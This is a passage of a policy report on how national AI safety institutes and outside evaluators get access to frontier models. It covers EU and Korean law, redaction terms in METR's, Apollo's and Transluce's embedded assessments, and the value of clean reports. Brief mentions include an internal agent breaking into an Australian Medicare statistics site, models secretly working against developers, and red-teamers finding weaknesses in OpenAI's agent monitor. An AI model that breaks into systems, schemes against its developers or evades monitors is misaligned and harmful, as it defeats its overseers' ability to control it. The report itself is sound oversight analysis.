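SaferAI has a different conflict, because it helped organise a letter in July urging the Commission to use its new powers early and actively. It may be right, and its position makes it unlikely to be captured by developers. But a developer facing a fine could complain that one of the testers had campaigned for penalties.

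The July regulation sets independence rules for experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a model. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the two have had any contracts over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and stay independent throughout the appointment. The developer can object to the choice of expert, and the Commission can dismiss an expert whose circumstances change.

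These rules are sensible but have two weaknesses. First, the Commission must consider an expert's recent contract with a developer, but the contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. A ban might leave nobody to appoint, because specialists in testing frontier models are scarce and developers are their main customers. Second, the regulation sets no waiting period before an expert can work for the company they tested. By contrast, outside advisers who see confidential files on a developer's behalf must report certain new jobs for three years after an investigation.

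It's unclear whether the rules apply to the existing contractors. The Commission can appoint experts through ordinary procurement, so it could give these contractors a formal role in an evaluation and check their independence at that point. But it chose FAR.AI's group in February, five months before it adopted the rules.

### What a small member state can ask for

The AI Act gives a safety institute in Estonia or Portugal no power of its own to test an American model. The institute can get help from the European Commission's AI Office through its country's market surveillance authority, the body that enforces product rules. Under the amended Article 75, an authority that suspects a breach in a product the office supervises can ask the office to investigate. The office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

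Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 were each the latest version for less than three months, so an authority could ask about a model and get an answer only after the successor had gone on sale.

An authority has a faster route when it is investigating a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, and can't get information about the model inside it. The AI Office can then enforce access to the information and must, within 30 days, pass on what it considers relevant. The authority receives only information, not the model itself, and must keep confidential material secret.

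This is still more than Japan or Australia can demand. A small member state also has a seat on the AI Board, where it can nominate a subject for attention. The main benefit is that the AI Office negotiates for a market of about 450 million people. The risk is that all 27 countries depend on one office's willingness to act, which may depend on trade relations with Washington.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

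South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 12 lets the science minister run an AI safety institute, which had already opened in November 2024 inside ETRI, a government-funded research institute. The institute's tasks include studying risks, developing evaluation methods and cooperating with other countries. The Act gives it a firmer legal basis than most of its counterparts, but none of these tasks comes with a right to obtain a model.

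Article 32 requires developers of the largest models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and submit the results to the minister. A decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the EU's figure, and adds further criteria. Because these are reporting duties, the government learns what developers found in their own tests.

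Under Article 40, the minister can demand material from a company suspected of breaking these rules and can send officials to inspect its premises. Officials might try to use this power to examine a model, but it belongs to the ministry and depends on a suspected breach, so it would be a poor basis for routine testing before release.

The Act applies to conduct abroad that affects South Korean users or the South Korean market. Foreign companies above certain thresholds for revenue or users must appoint a domestic representative, who submits the safety reports and answers to the government. This gives officials a contact in Seoul, but the model and the engineers remain in California.

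| | European Union | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Commission can request them | Developers report; ministry can demand more if it suspects a breach |
| Testing a model | Commission can demand access | No express right |
| Training threshold for the largest models | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations, plus other criteria |
| Foreign developers | Must appoint a representative | Must appoint one above certain thresholds |
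| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 30 million won |

Thirty million won is roughly US$20,000, and the government promised at least a year without fines. A fine that small would matter little to a company the size of OpenAI, although an official finding that it had broken the law might matter more.

The Korean institute therefore still needs developers' consent for the tests that matter most. It is unclear whether the institute has an early-access agreement with any American developer. Without one, it can still test open-weight models, as it did in the international network's exercise on agents.

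### Britain's unfulfilled plan for a statute

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, promised a law that would make developers' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body. The law would have addressed both the institute's dependence on developers' consent and its place inside a ministry. Two years later, Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that the institute still had no power to compel access.

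The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the nearest thing to a current bill on access. In October 2026, according to Butcher, Kanishka Narayan was preparing amendments to it that would tighten the duty of companies running critical infrastructure to report AI-related breaches. The amendments would not give the institute a right to test models.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri recommend a different response to the loss of access in September. They want the institute to help build a British industry of testing firms and do more research of its own, so that its value depends less on seeing models first. This would make the institute more resilient, but the new firms would need access to models too.

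### Objections to compulsory testing

A developer might stop selling in a country that insists on testing. In 2024 Apple delayed its AI features in the EU, citing EU competition rules. The risk is greater for small countries because much of a test's cost is the same whatever the country's size. Suppose a compulsory test costs a developer €5 million in staff time and delay, and the developer earns €2 a year from each resident. Estonia, with 1.4 million people, would bring in €2.8 million, so the developer would do better to leave. The EU as a whole would bring in about €900 million.

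Small countries can reduce this risk by acting together, as EU members do, or by accepting a test that another country has already required. For example, South Korea or Australia could let a developer submit the results of an EU evaluation. They would then need the Commission to share those results, which confidentiality rules could prevent. A country could also limit compulsory tests to the few most capable models, whose developers have the most revenue to lose by leaving.

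Compelled access may also be shallow. A company can comply fully with an order while its engineers answer no questions and its lawyers review every email. The EU's regulation deals with the technical side by allowing access equal to an employee's and forbidding constraints that "materially impede" an evaluation, but it can't make an engineer mention that a test is badly designed. The Commission also has to know what to request, which is difficult for a small team that has never worked inside the company.

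Developers have a reason to hide flaws from a tester that can also fine them. Under a voluntary arrangement, a developer may show the British institute an embarrassing flaw to get help with it, but it might hide the same flaw from the AI Office because the finding could become evidence against it. One solution is to have an institute do the testing and a separate regulator impose the penalties. The institute would still need a legal right to access, and developers would want to know which findings it must pass on to the regulator.

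A legal right to access would still make it easier for an institute to publish unfavorable results, because an offended developer could withdraw only the extras it provides voluntarily. Those extras may be valuable, so a law would reduce the pressure to please developers without removing it.

The hardest objection is that another government can forbid the access that the law requires. During the June export ban, an EU order to hand over Mythos 5 would have forced Anthropic to choose between a European fine and disobeying the US government, and it would almost certainly have chosen the fine. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5 & Mythos 5* describes the ban as a "kill switch" becoming real.

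The EU could respond by refusing to allow the model on its market before testing it. That would give an American company a reason to lobby its own government for an exception. Even a legal duty in Britain might have helped in September, when the White House reportedly made a request rather than an order, because Anthropic could have replied that British law required it to give access.

But withdrawing a model would hurt European customers, including those who use it to defend their systems, and the US government could retaliate. Tech Policy Press recounts that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under competition rules for digital markets, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". Commission officials may therefore hesitate to use a power the law plainly gives them.

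The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) argues that the AI Office should be able to evaluate hacking abilities itself rather than rely on developers' assurances. The Commission is working with ENISA on a secure testing platform, which Techzine reports is due by the end of 2026. In January 2027 the AI Office will hold a workshop on giving outside evaluators long-term access inside developers. In its *Call for participants*, the Commission asks on what grounds a developer might redact or delay an evaluator's report, and for how long. The law does not yet specify either.

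## METR and OpenAI's embedded assessors: written terms on publication

Several non-governmental evaluators have agreed with Anthropic and OpenAI on when a developer may redact or delay an evaluator's report, and have published much of what they agreed. These evaluators have no legal power over the developers, so their terms are a fair guide to what a small national institute could get by asking.

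The newest agreements are for embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer, ideally with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, makes the main argument for them in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

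In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give such a team employee-like access and compared the team to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's Sam Altman then made a similar pledge. Both companies also promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to six staff of METR, the American non-profit that had tested Mythos 5.1. Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. It wants to withhold information that would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture,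 get less access and more limited rights to publish.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments but does accept free tokens, the units in which developers meter the use of their models. METR can afford to refuse fees because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic also supplies METR with equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Amodei described the arrangement as a unilateral commitment, so Anthropic can presumably end it without METR's agreement.

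The first results came out on 5 November. METR had used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to study how much faster Anthropic now improves its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed about fifteen employees and went through internal data over eleven weeks. METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

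METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers can't check most of the reasoning. The evaluators were still free to publish their main conclusions, and they included a table of the important evidence they could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

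Those redactions were broad. METR describes Anthropic's right to redact as covering any non-public information, which is much broader than the October announcement suggests. The study began two months before that announcement, so older terms may have applied. The subject also made heavy redaction likely, because an estimate of how fast a company's research is going depends on the computing and training details that the company most wants to hide from competitors. A test of how well a model's filters block questions about pathogens would probably lose much less to redaction.

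METR published an unwelcome finding on the same day. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

METR had read the private version of the risk report, which let it check the public wording. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the two. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just under 2, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was defensible, but only someone with both versions could see how close the estimate was to 2.

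### Four assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI announced its agreements with assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the scope of each assessor's work. Apollo is to examine whether OpenAI's training encourages models to work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice if they did. METR is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is to help monitor and debug training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz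 thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work, which seems right.

The table compares three of the five arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts |
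| Computing power | Anthropic supplies tokens | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| What the developer can redact | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Right to disclose the effect of redactions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in the most detail. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Such screening is a normal precaution, but it could also let a company exclude its strongest critics.

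Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings. The published terms don't specify who can end the pilot early.

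Apollo accepted an unusual rule that it can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it in interviews unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from having an employee's guess reported as fact, but it may also prevent Apollo from publishing something embarrassing that an employee reveals. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

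By early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. The dispute is about scope, which can matter more than redaction because an evaluator can describe the effect of redacting a document it has read, but may never learn of a problem in training records it wasn't allowed to see.

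Apollo could complain because OpenAI had agreed to let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential.

### The secrets that each publication constraint protects

The mildest constraint is factual review, in which the developer reads a draft and points out errors. An evaluator new to a company's systems can easily misread an internal log or leave in a codename that reveals an unannounced product. But a discussion of facts can turn into a negotiation over tone. An evaluator can limit this by asking for written comments and keeping the final say on wording.

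Redacting a passage can protect trade secrets, personal data or a working method for bypassing a model's safeguards. But a developer can describe almost anything unpublished as confidential, and the removed passages may contain the evidence for the conclusion. Apollo's agreement therefore forbids OpenAI to request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. This rule is hard to enforce because the developer can nearly always give another reason, so it helps if the evaluator can explain publicly how a redaction affected its argument.

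Delaying publication protects a secret that will soon lose its value, such as an unpatched vulnerability or a launch date. Security researchers commonly give software companies 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. That is a long time for frontier models; Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 after 69 days. The delay also needs a fixed end, because a developer that can keep renewing it effectively has a veto over publication.

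A veto lets a company block a whole report or everything on a subject. The best justification for a veto is that revealing even the existence of something, such as an unannounced model, would be sensitive. METR's terms at Anthropic rule out a veto over METR's reports. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it agreed not to publish any results about such models. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare statistics site was also internal, so a similar rule would prevent an institute from telling the public about that kind of system.

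### How much a clean report is worth

Suppose that 20 per cent of new models have a serious flaw, and that testers find the flaw 70 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. Of 1,000 models, 200 are flawed. The testers catch 140 of these and miss 60. Those 60 and the 800 sound models all get clean reports, so a model with a clean report has a 60 in 860 chance of a serious flaw, or about 7 per cent.

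Now suppose developers can suppress findings, and that a report with a suppressed finding looks the same as a clean one.

| Share of findings suppressed | Reports that look clean | Flawed models among them | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 860 | 60 | 7% |
| Half | 930 | 130 | 14% |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

If developers suppress half of the findings, 70 of the 140 flawed models that the testers caught join the clean pile, and a clean report is only about half as reassuring. If they suppress everything, the report is worthless, because the chance of a flaw is the same 20 per cent as before the test. In general, if p is the initial chance of a flaw, d the share of flaws that testers find and s the share of findings that developers suppress, the chance of a flaw after a clean report is

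p × (1 − d × (1 − s)) / (1 − p × d × (1 − s))

A reader who doesn't know about the suppression will assume 7 per cent when the true figure is 14, which is a worse mistake than it appears from the table.

Disclosing that a redaction mattered helps readers even if the finding stays secret. Suppose developers still suppress half of the findings, but the evaluator must now add a notice whenever a redaction mattered to its conclusions. Developers also redact trade secrets, so some notices will appear where there was no finding to suppress. Say this happens in a quarter of the 860 cases where the testers found nothing. Then 285 reports have a notice but no published finding, and 85 of those models, or 30 per cent, are flawed. The remaining 645 reports have no notice, and 45 of those models are flawed, which brings the figure back to 7 per cent.

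So readers can again trust a clean report without a notice, and they know to be wary of the others. They still don't know what the flaw is, or which of the 285 models have one. If every report has a notice, readers can't use the notices to tell the models apart, and the chance of a flaw is again 14 per cent. So it matters that METR can disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information, as well as whether anything was redacted.

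METR's notices vary. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, states that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where the report notes it. The November notice was far more worrying. METR has also seen the complete version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and judged the redactions using four criteria (METR, 2026).

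The example leaves a lot out. Real flaws vary in severity, and developers probably most want to suppress the worst ones. Testers also raise false alarms, and a factual review would catch some of them. Developers may also fix a flaw before release and suppress only the account of it. The public then loses information about the company's record, but the model is safer than you would infer from the numbers.

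A finding can also be partly public, which the example ignores. METR published its conclusions about Anthropic without most of the evidence. This is much better than publishing nothing, but readers have to trust METR's judgement. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards this way, because the field has no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Accountants can certify a company's books without publishing every invoice because they broadly agree on how to add them up, but two competent AI evaluators could read the same evidence and disagree.

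### Security requirements and what they cost

Developers can't be expected to open their systems to an evaluator that might leak information. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a RUSI report based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, sorts the risks into seven categories. Someone could steal the model, reconstruct its abilities, tamper with it or learn how to get past its safeguards. An evaluator could also expose information by accident, have its passwords or keys stolen, or keep its access after the test has ended.

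The report rates these risks for six types of access, from ordinary queries to access to a model's internals, its training data and the computers that run it. It then proposes technical, procedural and contractual protections and assigns each to the developer, the evaluator or both. As in other security work, evaluators should have only the access they need, for only as long as they need it, and should assume that someone will break in. Google supported the study. It covers private evaluators and not government regulators, but a state institute would face most of the same demands.

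METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know which unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. Even so, METR (2026) disclosed in a security update that thieves stole a key to its account for public models in March 2026 and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR found no sign that anyone had obtained sensitive information, but it increased its spending on security.

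Much of this spending doesn't shrink with the size of the institute. If a secure test room and its staff cost A$1 million a year, that would be under 1 per cent of the British institute's regular budget but 13 per cent of the A$7.9 million a year that Australia's institute will eventually get.

Embedded evaluators work on the company's premises with the company's devices, which moves much of the cost to the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the British research organisation GovAI, counts the stronger security of this arrangement as an advantage. But a developer that owns the laptops may be able to see which tests the evaluators run. The European Commission can order a developer to turn off logging during an evaluation, while embedded evaluators would have to negotiate for that.

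### Terms a national institute could copy

The easiest term to copy is the notice that a redaction affected the conclusions. It reveals none of the developer's secrets, and a developer would find it hard to justify refusing it. An institute could also publish a list of the access it requested and what the developer refused, as Transluce plans to. In September 2026, such a list would have given the public an official record of the missing British test of Mythos 5.1, instead of anonymous briefings to newspapers.

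Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Nothing obvious prevents a government body from doing the same, but the Forum's other conditions would be harder to meet. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over 100 signatories, asks that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developers. The British institute's ministry is a customer of Anthropic, and the Australian institute's department wants the company's investment, ties that the institutes could disclose but couldn't end.

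Secrecy laws prevent national institutes from copying some of these terms. A non-profit can report that a developer removed a finding about biological weapons, but civil servants might break the law by publishing even that notice if the finding drew on classified intelligence. A developer may also fear that journalists will use freedom-of-information laws to obtain whatever it shows a public body. The exemptions to these laws can be strong, though. Australian officials withheld the confidentiality deed when they released their papers on Anthropic.

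Staff numbers are also an obstacle. The Japanese institute had about 30 staff in March 2026, so sending six people to one developer would take a fifth of them, compared with 3 per cent of Britain's. But even a small institute could spare two people for three weeks, and a visit of that size can be useful. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and had found several new weaknesses.

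Protecting those two people from a US government decision would be harder. The June export order would have barred a visiting Japanese official from Anthropic's newest models. When Anthropic confined Mythos 5.1 to American organisations in September, METR could still test it because it is American. A foreign institute would not meet that condition, even with a contract modelled on METR's.

States can offer developers some things that METR can't. The RUSI report lists theft by state-sponsored hackers among the dangers of outside access, and intelligence agencies may know which groups are attempting it and how they work. A government could brief a developer's security staff before a test and share what it knows about terrorists' interest in a particular pathogen to make the testers' questions more realistic. It can also vet its own people more thoroughly than a private employer can. This gives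 a small state with a good intelligence service more bargaining power than its budget alone would. But it also adds another constraint on publication, because the report will then contain the government's secrets as well as the developer's.

### Whether embedded assessors can stay independent

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from auditing Anthropic. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The comparison with bank supervisors fails on this last point, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

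Some people have also worked for both evaluators and developers. Mikita Balesni helped found Apollo before he went to OpenAI, and Jasmine Wang led a team at the British institute before she returned to OpenAI. According to press reports that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. Working alongside a developer's staff every day for four months could strengthen personal ties, which may make it harder for an evaluator to write that an engineer's safeguards don't work.

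The best reply is what the evaluators have published so far. METR disclosed how much Anthropic had redacted and disputed the company's account of its own threshold. Transluce wrote in its announcement that its access was not employee-like, and Apollo complained less than a month into its pilot. This is stronger evidence than a conflict-of-interest policy, but it has limits. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, and its finding of faster progress supported a concern Amodei had already raised publicly. Publishing that finding probably carried little risk, as with the British institute's warning about the first Mythos.

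METR can't force Anthropic to do anything, as Gyges points out, but evaluators can still be useful if they give outsiders information they would otherwise lack. To get that information, evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk. After OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, saying that the firings have made former colleagues afraid to speak openly and work with outside experts. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The letter gives only their side, but if their account is accurate, an evaluator could keep all its contractual rights and still learn less.

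GovAI recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months, and a clear way to escalate disputes. Regular reports would make it harder for a developer to end an arrangement quietly, because outsiders would notice a missing report. OpenAI's first agreements fall short of these recommendations. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, and the two sides haven't settled the details of the broader assessment they intend to begin in early 2027.
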